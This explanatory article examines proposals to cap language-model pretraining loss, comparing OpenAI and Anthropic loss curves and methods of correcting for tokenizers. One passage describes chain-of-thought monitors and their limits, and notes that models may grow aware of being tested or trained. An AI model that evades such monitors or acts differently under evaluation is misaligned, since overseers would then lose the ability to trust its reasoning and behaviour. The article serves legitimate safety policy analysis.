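# Comparing and verifying perplexity scores across AI developers

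## What is a perplexity cap, and what has been proposed?

A perplexity cap is a proposed limit on how well AI developers' language models may predict text. Developers who adopted one would agree on a score and would not build models that predict better than that until they had met a stated safety condition. The score is perplexity, or more often its logarithm, which researchers call the loss. Both numbers fall as a model improves, so the cap is a minimum value for the score. Under a loss cap of 0.70, a developer could train a model to a loss of 0.71 but not 0.69.

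Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, brought the idea into public debate on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The essay also included OpenAI's scores, which the company had never published before. Pachocki wrote that releasing them took some thought, since they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

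AI companies already measure perplexity internally. OpenAI has tracked it privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But each developer measures it on its own private text, splits that text into pieces in its own way, and reports the result itself. A cap that binds several companies needs scores that are comparable across them, and so far nobody has produced such scores for the leading companies' closed models.

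### Tokens, training and test text

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words and sometimes whole words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Developers use different tokenizers, so the same page might be 800 tokens at one company and 1,000 at another. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, based on all the tokens so far.

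Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it assigns a higher probability to the tokens that did occur. The result is a base model, which will continue any text it is given but does not yet behave like an assistant. The second stage, post-training, teaches it to do so. This stage includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining equips the model with knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. The scores in Pachocki's essay are for base models, so they describe a system before it becomes the assistant that most users would recognise.

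The test text must be new to the model. If a passage was in the training data, the model may predict it well from memory, and the score would then show little about how well it predicts other text. Developers therefore keep some text, called held-out data, out of training. They also try to prevent contamination, which is the presence of test text or close copies of it in the training data. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI has used code from its internal software as held-out data since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

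### Loss and perplexity

To score a model, one runs it over the held-out text and notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of those probabilities:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding text)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, exp(L). The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit of loss is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

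A tokenizer might split the code fragment "for i in range" into four tokens. The fragment follows other code, so the model has context for predicting even the first token. The probabilities below are invented, but they give a result close to OpenAI's recent scores.

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | −ln p (nats) | −log₂ p (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| for | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
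| i | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.00 |
| in | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.32 |
| range | 0.40 | 0.916 | 1.32 |
| Total | | 3.219 | 4.64 |

Dividing 3.219 by four gives a loss of 0.805 nats per token, and exp(0.805) gives a perplexity of 2.24. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens at each step. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the same result: their product is 0.04, or one in 25, and the fourth root of 25 is 2.24.

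One very poor prediction can dominate the loss. If the model had given "range" a probability of 0.001 and the other three predictions were unchanged, the loss would be 2.30 and the perplexity 10. A probability of zero for any token that occurred would make the loss infinite.

Because of this sensitivity to confidence, a less accurate model can have the lower perplexity. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and some wrong token 0.5. Its top guess is always wrong, yet its perplexity is 2.5. Another model gives the right token 0.9 three times out of four and 0.001 the fourth time. Its top guess is right three times out of four, but its perplexity is about 6.1. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows analytically that perplexity does not always select the more accurate of two models, and that it favors a more confident model only if that model's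 accuracy has risen to match. My invented example is extreme, and large models trained in similar ways are unlikely to differ this much, but a loss figure still does not measure how often a model is right.

OpenAI reports loss rather than perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the company's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and under 0.8 for the newest models. That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to about 2.2, over a period in which chatbots went from novelty to research tool. A small difference in loss can mean a large difference in the probability of a long text, because loss is an average per token and the probabilities multiply. If one model's loss is 0.1 nats lower than another's, the probability it gives a 1,000-token file is e^100, or roughly 10^43, times as high.

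### Why prediction is compression

Pachocki describes pretraining as training "a compressor", and treats that word as equivalent to "predictor". The two are exactly equivalent, as the code fragment above shows.

Suppose two people have identical copies of the model, and one wants to send the other "for i in range" in as few bits as possible. They can use arithmetic coding. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "for" gets half. The sender then divides that half among the possible second tokens, keeps the share that belongs to "i", and repeats this for the remaining tokens. The width of the interval shrinks from 1 to 0.5, then 0.125, 0.1 and finally 0.04. The sender transmits a binary number inside the last interval. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and at each step picks the token whose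 share contains that number.

A narrow interval takes more bits to specify than a wide one. A width of 0.04 takes log₂(25), or 4.64 bits, the total in the right-hand column of the table. Real messages come in whole bits, so a four-token message wastes some space, but *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) notes that for long sequences arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum. The loss is that minimum divided by the number of tokens, measured in nats instead of bits. An algorithm that lowers the loss in pretraining therefore shortens the compressed file that the model could make from its training text.

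The equivalence also holds in reverse. A file of the letter A repeated a million times compresses to almost nothing, while a million random bytes barely compress at all. Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, concludes that every compressor contains a hidden probability model. He tested this on gzip, an ordinary file-compression program with no neural network and no training. He primed it with Shakespeare and searched for the continuations it compressed best. The output was mostly nonsense, but it was laid out as a play, with speakers' names in capitals and some real phrases.

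Modern neural networks do far better. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105,388,353 bytes, about 0.84 bits per byte, and took second place on a public compression benchmark that has run for more than 20 years. That total includes the decoder and the trained weights that the receiver needs at the start. A developer's loss figure includes neither, because the calculation assumes that the receiver already has the model. Leaving them out would understate how much data must be sent to a receiver without the model, but it is the right choice for Pachocki's purpose, which is to measure what a trained model can do with new text, however large the model is.

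### From compression to general ability

The connection between a compression score and intelligence is less obvious. Pachocki's argument for it starts from how developers build AI systems. In his account, their many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. He contrasts this with conventional software, which AI might resemble from a distance, and in which each capability has a separate technique behind it.

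The link between prediction and ability is easiest to see in code. A model can lower its loss a good deal by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. After that, the tokens with high loss are the difficult ones. Suppose a test file states what a function should return for a certain input, and the next token is that value. Knowing common phrases is not enough to predict the value, so a model that gives it a high probability must have some way of working out what the function does. To lower its loss further, a model must increasingly get better at predicting tokens like this one, and a large body of text contains them from nearly every field people write about.

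Pachocki also associates GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 with the first productive chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. He said that losses below 0.8 came with the "emergence of transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*). According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76.

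Loss has also stayed informative across several generations of models, whereas benchmarks for particular skills lose their value once models score near the top. It can still be measured if AI systems take over much of the work of designing their successors. A limit on computing power would not account for improvements in research methods, which extract more from the same computation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, since efficiency gains appear to drive a large part of the acceleration in AI research.

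The record supports the claim that new abilities have tended to arrive as the loss fell. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a particular loss brings a particular ability, because people matched the two only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted where on its vertical axis each capability would appear. Raschka finds the correlation with real-world performance fascinating, but stresses that the chart measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks. Compression is also only one proposed definition of intelligence. Others listed in He's account of the Wikipedia project include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's (the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments) and François Chollet's (efficiency in acquiring new skills).

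Researchers cannot say at what loss a given dangerous ability will appear, so they cannot set the cap just above that loss. Whoever chooses the cap has to leave a margin for surprises, and the size of that margin is a matter of judgement.

### The proposal of 22 November

In the essay, Pachocki wants the leading developers to establish shared norms for evaluating very capable models by the time anyone first uses them. These norms would cover transparency and the testing of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone".

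Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. These monitors check the reasoning a model writes out for signs of misbehaviour, which works only as long as that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Pachocki expects the currently dominant forms of alignment auditing, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, to degrade further. He also expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained.

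The rule would pair a lower limit on loss with a safety milestone. No developer would go below the first limit until the first milestone had been reached, and the developers would then agree on a second pair. Pachocki hopes the first limit would lead to a framework for setting later ones.

Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki's essay expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them today. He does not propose this range as the limit. The range includes 0.693, which equals one bit per token, or a perplexity of 2, but this is not a natural threshold because it depends on OpenAI's tokenizer and the OpenAI code used as the test. The same model would get a different number on another company's test.

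OpenAI's chief scientist has warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle.

### What the proposal leaves open

Pachocki does not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, as Stanciuc pointed out the next day. Pachocki also does not specify common test data, so a number such as 0.70 has no fixed meaning. The milestone is an example rather than a requirement that a developer could pass or fail. Abu-Fadel added that nobody is responsible for checking whether companies comply.

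Some of this vagueness seems deliberate. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected within hours that comparing scores without adjustment would be unfair to Anthropic, because the tokenizer for its Claude models produces more tokens per word. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam defended the essay, answering that it was not a specific proposal and that the adjustment would not be hard. Davidmanheim granted that the words "and other measurements" leave room for an adjustment, but thought that a good-faith effort at a common rule should not require the other side to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

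Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses of the measure. Developers' scores are hard to compare because their test data and tokenizers differ. The loss does not directly show which tasks a model can carry out. It also does not reflect gains made outside pretraining, which Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found to be large among open-weight models. Nobody knows what loss a perfect predictor would reach on a given text, so the remaining room for improvement is also unknown.

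Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the essay the same day, calling it "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while", but his praise did not make the proposal company policy. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the data and included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan argued that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which any complete scheme would need to mitigate.

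## What do the published OpenAI and Anthropic scores show, and why do they not share a scale?

Kaplan's reply provided a second loss curve in addition to OpenAI's, so outsiders can now see how pretraining has gone at two leading developers. The table summarizes both curves. Each model was tested on only one set of code, either OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and lower scores are better.

| Date | Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Loss on Anthropic's code |
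|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | | 0.313 |
| Early 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | | 0.295 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 0.904 | |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | | 0.279 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | o3 | 0.902 | |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | | 0.250 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | | 0.248 |
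| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | | 0.243 |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | | 0.237 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | |
| November 2026 | OpenAI internal model | 0.732 | |
| November 2026 | Anthropic internal model | | 0.225 |

Anthropic's figures and OpenAI's three-decimal figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the two companies' charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives the same losses for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. The date for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November.

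OpenAI's test text is its internal source code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, describes it as a fixed held-out dataset and counts 13 models with published scores. The scores are for base models. The entry for o3, a reasoning model, is therefore the loss of its base model, which is why it is almost the same as GPT-4o's. The chart shows log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, in nats per token (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026).

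Anthropic also uses code from its own codebase, and Kaplan calls the quantity pretraining loss. If Anthropic's figures are also in nats per token, its best internal model has a perplexity of 1.25, compared with 2.08 for OpenAI's.

### Why the lower number does not show a lead

The OpenAI and Anthropic losses in the table are not on the same scale. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, far better than any model OpenAI has scored. OpenAI's best internal model has a loss of 0.732, even though it came more than three and a half years later, after the company's models had begun to solve open mathematical problems. Claude 1 was not the better model, so the difference must come mostly from the tests.

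Codebases vary widely in how predictable they are. Some tokens are almost certain from the code before them, such as closing brackets, indentation, or the tenth copy of the same import line. Others are harder to predict because they depend on what the program is for. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.02 on the easy tokens and 1.44 on the hard ones. Its loss is 0.73 on a codebase with equal numbers of each, and 0.23 on a codebase where 85% of the tokens are easy. In this example, a single model gets almost exactly the scores of the two internal models because the codebases differ.

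The amount of preceding text also affects the score, because when the input already includes the rest of a project, it contains most of the project's function names. The tokenizer matters too, and whether the loss is divided by tokens or bytes could alone account for a gap this large. If OpenAI's tokens average 3.5 bytes of code, then 0.732 nats per token is 0.21 nats per byte, slightly below Anthropic's figure.

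One of the two models may be much better at predicting code, but comparing 0.225 with 0.732 does not show which.

### Do the slopes compare?

Kaplan accepts that the levels cannot be compared. According to oaoage, he holds that each company measures on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared. Comparing slopes is a weaker claim than comparing levels, but it still needs some qualification.

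The rate at which loss falls, in nats per year, has the same problem as the loss itself. If the model in the example above improves so that its loss on hard tokens falls from 1.44 to 1.24, its overall loss falls by 0.10 on the first codebase and by 0.03 on the second. The same improvement therefore looks more than three times as large on the first codebase. OpenAI's published loss has fallen by 0.258 since GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's by 0.088 since Claude 1, but a difference of that size could easily come from the code each developer tests on.

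Percentage declines in loss don't fully solve the problem of different scales, because they depend on where each series begins. OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 26% and Anthropic's by about 28%, which suggests similar progress. But part of that similarity arises because OpenAI's series starts with GPT-3.5, which is older than Claude 1, the first model in Anthropic's series. If OpenAI's series starts instead with GPT-4, which came out in the same month as Claude 1, the decline is only about 20%.

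The larger difficulty is that a loss of zero is out of reach. Some tokens in a program are arbitrary, such as the name of a variable, the wording of a comment or the order of two lines that do not affect each other. Even a perfect predictor could only spread its probability over the reasonable options. Its loss on a given text is the floor for that text, and any real model's loss is the floor plus a part that better prediction could remove:

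L = E + R

Here E is the floor and R is the reducible part. E depends on the text (and on the tokenizer), so OpenAI's code and Anthropic's have different floors, and nobody knows either of them. When a model's loss falls from L₀ to L₁, the share of reducible loss that has gone is

(L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − E)

The ordinary percentage is this formula with E set to zero. The table below shows what happens with two invented pairs of floors.

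| Floor on OpenAI's code | Floor on Anthropic's code | Reducible loss removed, OpenAI | Reducible loss removed, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26% | 28% |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 66% | 41% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 37% | 78% |

OpenAI has removed a much larger share of its removable loss than Anthropic under the second pair of floors, and the reverse is true under the third. The published scores are compatible with both, because they show only that each floor is below the best model's loss, which is 0.732 on OpenAI's code and 0.225 on Anthropic's. The share removed could be anywhere from 26% to nearly 100% for OpenAI and from 28% to nearly 100% for Anthropic. The raw percentages would rank the companies correctly if the floor were the same fraction of the starting loss on both datasets, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

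A developer could estimate its own floor the usual way, by training models with increasing amounts of computation, fitting a curve to their losses, and finding the value at which the curve would level off. This requires extrapolating far beyond the data, and the answer depends on the type of curve, but it would narrow the range. Outsiders cannot do this with OpenAI's chart because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same plot with training computation on that axis instead.

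Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are not very concerned about the unknown floor on loss. They treat it as a problem for deciding when to apply a limit, and they think the case for slowing down is already clear. That is a reasonable answer for a single developer deciding whether to stop now, but it does not help compare two developers, because the same fall in loss can cover little of the remaining distance to the floor on one dataset and most of it on another.

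### The bend in the curves

The factor by which a curve's slope changes within a series carries over from one dataset to another, at least approximately, so it is safer to compare than the slope itself. If a model's loss on Anthropic's code were a constant plus a multiple of its loss on OpenAI's, switching tests would multiply every slope by the same number. A curve that became seven times steeper on one test would then become seven times steeper on the other, whatever the floors. The real relationship need not be a straight line, and over a wide range of models it probably is not.

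Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's released models. The first falls by about 0.022 a year. The second, which starts after a break in February 2026, falls by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. That ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times. The first slope is close to zero because OpenAI built several years of products on base models with nearly the same loss, and dividing by such a small slope gives a large and unstable ratio.

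Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, though by less. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, its loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the internal model of November, it fell by 0.043 a year, a little over twice as fast. This calculation uses three points, whereas METR fitted a line through a dozen. It also includes an unreleased model, which METR left out of its fit. Without the internal models, the fall since April is 0.013, and most of the acceleration disappears.

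That sensitivity suggests that the horizontal axes differ. In August 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a loss of 0.248, but it already had an internal model at 0.238. Its public models did not reach that level until Fable 5.2. A curve of released models therefore lags the company's actual progress by a few months, and the lag can change with decisions about products and safety testing. If OpenAI's lag shortened in 2026, its curve would look steeper than its research progress was. OpenAI has disclosed the score of only one unreleased model, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

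### Is OpenAI's series consistent with itself?

OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same fixed snapshot of code, which avoids the most obvious problem with comparing their scores. If the company had drawn a fresh sample for each model, a change in how its engineers write software could have looked like a change in the models.

The denominator may still have changed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the cl100k tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o introduced o200k, which has about 200,000. On his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the switch. A larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer, longer tokens, so the total loss is divided among fewer tokens and the average per token rises.

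Even a small difference in token count would affect these comparisons. Suppose o200k splits OpenAI's code into 3% fewer tokens than the older tokenizer did, and OpenAI made no correction. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.877 on the older tokenizer. Its improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.033 instead of 0.006, so much of the plateau would be due to the tokenizer. OpenAI's overall fall since GPT-3.5 would be 28% rather than 26%, the same as Anthropic's. The decline before 2026 would be steeper and the bend in 2026 less sharp, but the bend would remain because the models on both sides of it came after the switch to o200k. The tokenizer could explain the bend only if it changed again in 2026.

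OpenAI also acknowledges that it has little held-out data, according to Mowshowitz. A small sample makes each score less precise, though OpenAI tested all the models on the same files, so a few unusually difficult ones would have raised every score. A separate problem is that the test contains only code. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from work such as "figuring out how much code to put in the training mix". A developer that trained on more code would lower its loss on this test, perhaps without much improvement in how well its model predicts legal opinions or chemistry papers. If OpenAI did this for its 2026 models, the curve would be a misleading record of general progress, even though it accurately tracked code prediction.

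The age of the snapshot could also affect the scores. If the code dates from the time of GPT-3.5, later models have read several more years of public text about the libraries and methods it uses, which would help them predict the code even without any general improvement. But public text accumulates gradually, so this is unlikely to explain a sudden change in February 2026.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, has raised the broader concern that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, given how little data was held out. Scores combining many benchmarks did not accelerate as much as OpenAI's loss, which supports Ord's concern because a fault in the loss measurement would produce that mismatch. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's alternative hypothesis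 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain why only the loss broke its trend. METR describes the note presenting this hypothesis as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research reports.

Anthropic's curve is some evidence that the bend in OpenAI's graph is not an artifact. It comes from Anthropic's own models, code and tokenizer, so a quirk in OpenAI's snapshot could not have caused its bend. But that bend is fainter and depends heavily on three internal models, so pretraining may have sped up in 2026 by less than OpenAI's graph suggests. OpenAI could settle much of this without releasing code by publishing the number of tokens and bytes that each tokenizer produces from the snapshot, along with the losses on a second held-out dataset.

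### Trends within one company

Mowshowitz thinks it is fine if the scores cannot be compared across developers at first, because people should initially care most about the relative path of models within one family. He called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their scores even on incompatible scales, and Anthropic did so four days later. The result supports his argument. Outsiders can learn more about the pace of each company's pretraining from its curve than they could from benchmark results alone, and the bend in OpenAI's curve would be harder to investigate without a second series.

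Trends are enough to detect a change, but a limit must also define the point at which each company has to stop. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one in which developers would use the measure individually. This might seem to avoid the need for a common scale, since each developer could take its own current loss as a baseline and promise not to go more than, say, 5% below it.

The unknown floors make that promise unequal. A 5% reduction would take OpenAI from 0.732 to 0.695 and Anthropic from 0.225 to 0.214. If the floors were 0.60 and 0.10, OpenAI would have to stop after removing 28% of its remaining reducible loss, and Anthropic after removing 9%. If the floors were 0.30 and 0.20, those figures would be 8% for OpenAI and 45% for Anthropic.

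## Can scores be corrected for different tokenizers?

Suppose two models each have a total loss of 250 nats on the same 1,000-byte file, so they predict it equally well. The first model's tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens, which gives a loss of 1.00 nats per token. The second model's tokenizer splits it into 325, which gives 0.77. This difference is as large as OpenAI's entire gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, but it comes only from how the tokenizers split the text.

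The usual correction is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens. A byte is the basic unit of a stored file (an English letter takes one, a Chinese character usually three), and this file has 1,000 bytes regardless of the tokenizer. Both models have a total loss of 250 nats, or 361 bits, so both score 0.36 bits per byte.

### The conversion

If a text has B bytes and a tokenizer cuts it into N tokens, a loss of L nats per token adds up to N × L nats. Dividing by ln 2 turns nats into bits, and dividing by B gives the score:

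bits per byte = (N × L) / (B × ln 2)

A developer that has already published a loss per token needs to add only the average bytes per token on the test text. The first model has a loss of 1.00 nats per token and averages 4 bytes per token, which gives 1.00 / (4 × 0.693) = 0.36 bits per byte. The second has a loss of 0.77 and averages 3.08 bytes per token, so its score is also 0.77 / (3.08 × 0.693) = 0.36.

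Another method converts one model's loss to the other's tokens by multiplying it by the first model's token count and dividing by the other's. Here, 0.77 × 325/250 gives 1.00. For perplexity, the ratio is an exponent, so P becomes P^(325/250). Taylor and McCoy's Weighted Perplexity Benchmark uses this perplexity version, with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 as the common reference. On a single text, the two methods rank models identically.

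Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* documents a software tool that already makes this correction. The tool runs two models on the same documents, each with its own tokenizer, and maps the token losses back onto the bytes. It then reports the gap between the models in bits per byte and lists the documents where it is widest.

### Would a limit per token be unfair to Anthropic?

As Davidmanheim pointed out, extra tokens lower the loss per token, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. In the example above, a limit of 0.80 nats per token would stop the second model's developer and let the first continue, even though the two models predict the file equally well.

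The OpenAI staff who replied that the adjustment was not hard were right about the arithmetic. But the losses in OpenAI's essay, including the range of 0.68 to 0.70, are measured in OpenAI's own tokens. A company with a finer tokenizer could not safely agree to a limit stated that way until the rule included the adjustment.

How unfair a comparison is depends on how much the tokenizers' token counts differ on the same text. Taylor and McCoy counted tokens for WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Llama 3's tokenizer produced 288,768 tokens. Google's Gemma produced 2.1% more, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5% more, DeepSeek 5.7% more and Mistral's Mixtral 13.8% more. They then scored 18 open models (19 according to their abstract). Correcting for the tokenizer raised Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity by 21.6%, the largest change, and reversed some rankings. Mixtral 8x7B had looked clearly better than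 Gemma 3 27B, at 4.10 against 4.74, but after the correction it was slightly worse, at 4.99 against 4.90.

The 21.6% is a change in perplexity. In loss, the correction for Mixtral is simply the 13.8% difference in token count.

The average number of bytes per token varies more between models for code than for English prose. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which ranks models by how well they compress text, gives this average for 80 models on several kinds of text.

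| Text | Median bytes per token | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 4.60 | 3.99 | 4.83 | 1.21 |
| English encyclopedia | 4.17 | 3.59 | 4.46 | 1.24 |
| Python code | 3.69 | 2.96 | 4.04 | 1.36 |
| C++ code | 3.36 | 2.72 | 3.73 | 1.37 |
| JavaScript code | 3.43 | 2.73 | 3.77 | 1.38 |
| Non-English encyclopedia | 3.38 | 1.88 | 4.17 | 2.22 |

Two models that predicted Python equally well could therefore differ by up to 36% in loss per token. If OpenAI's test code were all Python and its tokenizer fell within this range, its best internal model's score of 0.732 would equal between 0.26 and 0.36 bits per byte.

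OpenAI's published score of 0.732 is 3.25 times Anthropic's 0.225. If both are in nats per token, Anthropic's tokenizer would need to produce 3.25 times as many tokens as OpenAI's on the same code to explain the whole gap, far more than any difference in the table. Davidmanheim was probably right about the direction of the bias, but most of the gap must have other causes, such as the code itself or a different unit.

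He gave no token counts for Claude, but outsiders can get them because Anthropic's API has a function that returns the number of tokens in any submitted text. Meister (2026) used it in *TokEval* to work out roughly how Claude's tokenizer splits text. In one probe, she repeated a fragment many times. If the token count grew more slowly than the number of repetitions, the tokenizer was merging the fragments into longer tokens. Outsiders could use the same function to count Claude's tokens for any public body of code, and so calculate the ratio needed to set a fair limit.

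### What changes when only the tokenizer changes

Dividing by bytes corrects the units, but a tokenizer may also affect how well a model learns to predict. Meister tested this by training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers. The released collection, *Tokenizer ablations*, contains 220 models that use 94 different tokenizers. Models within each group share an architecture, training documents, document order and training settings. The largest 166 models have 1.27 billion parameters (adjustable weights); 97 of them were trained on a general mixture of text and 69 on mathematics and code. The other 54 have 0.22, 0.38 or 0.60 billion parameters.

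On held-out code, the models trained on mathematics and code scored between 0.377 and 0.403 bits per byte, excluding those whose tokenizers have a known defect. The worst score is 7% higher than the best. The highest scores include those of models whose tokenizers were built with the UnigramLM algorithm. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the pairs that most often occur together. Models using the byte-pair tokenizers that Meister built from a balanced mixture of languages, mathematics and code scored between 0.377 and 0.386, a much narrower range.

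One comparison in this set resembles a comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. Before byte-pair encoding starts, a fixed rule splits the text into chunks, and no token may span two chunks. Meister built some tokenizers with GPT-4o's rule and others with her approximation of Claude's. In the models trained on mathematics and code, the Claude-style rule gave scores 1.6% to 2.3% higher (worse). In the models trained on general text, the two rules gave nearly the same scores on code, 0.520 and 0.521. The real tokenizers also differ in vocabulary and in the text that the companies built them from, so this comparison tests only one of their differences. Still, it suggests that the remaining difference in scores is a few percent at most.

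Nobody has published this experiment at the scale of the leading models. Across the model sizes that Meister covered, the effect stayed about the same. The gap in code score between one UnigramLM tokenizer and one byte-pair tokenizer was 7.3% at 0.60 billion parameters and 7.1% at 1.27 billion. The ranking of the tokenizers was less stable, with about one pair in eight swapping places on general text between those two sizes.

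Correcting for tokenizers is harder in languages other than English. Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Compression*, trained models of about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters with six published tokenizers. The choice of tokenizer made a negligible difference on English tasks but a consistent one in translation, where a small model with a multilingual tokenizer could beat a large one with an English-centred tokenizer. The results from *Uncheatable Eval* are similar. After allowing for model size, the correlation between a model's bytes per token and its compression score was between about -0.25 and 0.25 for English and for code, but 0.53 for non-English encyclopedia text. Training data may explain part of that higher correlation, since a developer that cares about other languages probably improves both its tokenizer and its data for them.

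These differences are real, not measurement errors. A model and its tokenizer work as one system, and a system that needs 2% more bits for a file predicts it slightly worse. But small differences like this are a poor guide to ability. Two of Meister's tokenizers differ only in whether a token may run across a line break. The model using one of them scored 0.379 bits per byte on code and solved 1.6% of a set of short Python problems. The other model compressed the code slightly less well, at 0.383 bits per byte, but solved 21.6% of the problems.

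### Does bits per byte favour some tokenizers?

Researchers often call bits per byte "tokenizer-agnostic". *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes it this way and uses it to compare tokenizers across 31 languages. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), Schaeffer and Koyejo quote eight publications that make similar claims and argue that these claims are wrong.

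Their test uses models that have had no training. Such a model gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of V tokens, each token costs log₂ V bits:

bits per byte (untrained) = (N / B) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary raises an untrained model's loss per token but covers the text in fewer tokens, and the two effects do not cancel out. On English web text, the untrained score is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Vocabulary size is not the only factor. Two published tokenizers have 200,000 tokens each, but one allows tokens to span several words, and their untrained scores differ by 0.88 bits per byte, more than twice the entire score of the models in the opening example.

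The advantage comes from how developers build tokenizers. Byte-pair encoding learns its vocabulary from a sample of text, so common strings become single tokens, and even random guessing among those tokens favours common text. A tokenizer that cut text into blocks of equal length would have no such advantage, so an untrained model using it would score exactly 8 bits per byte whatever the block length.

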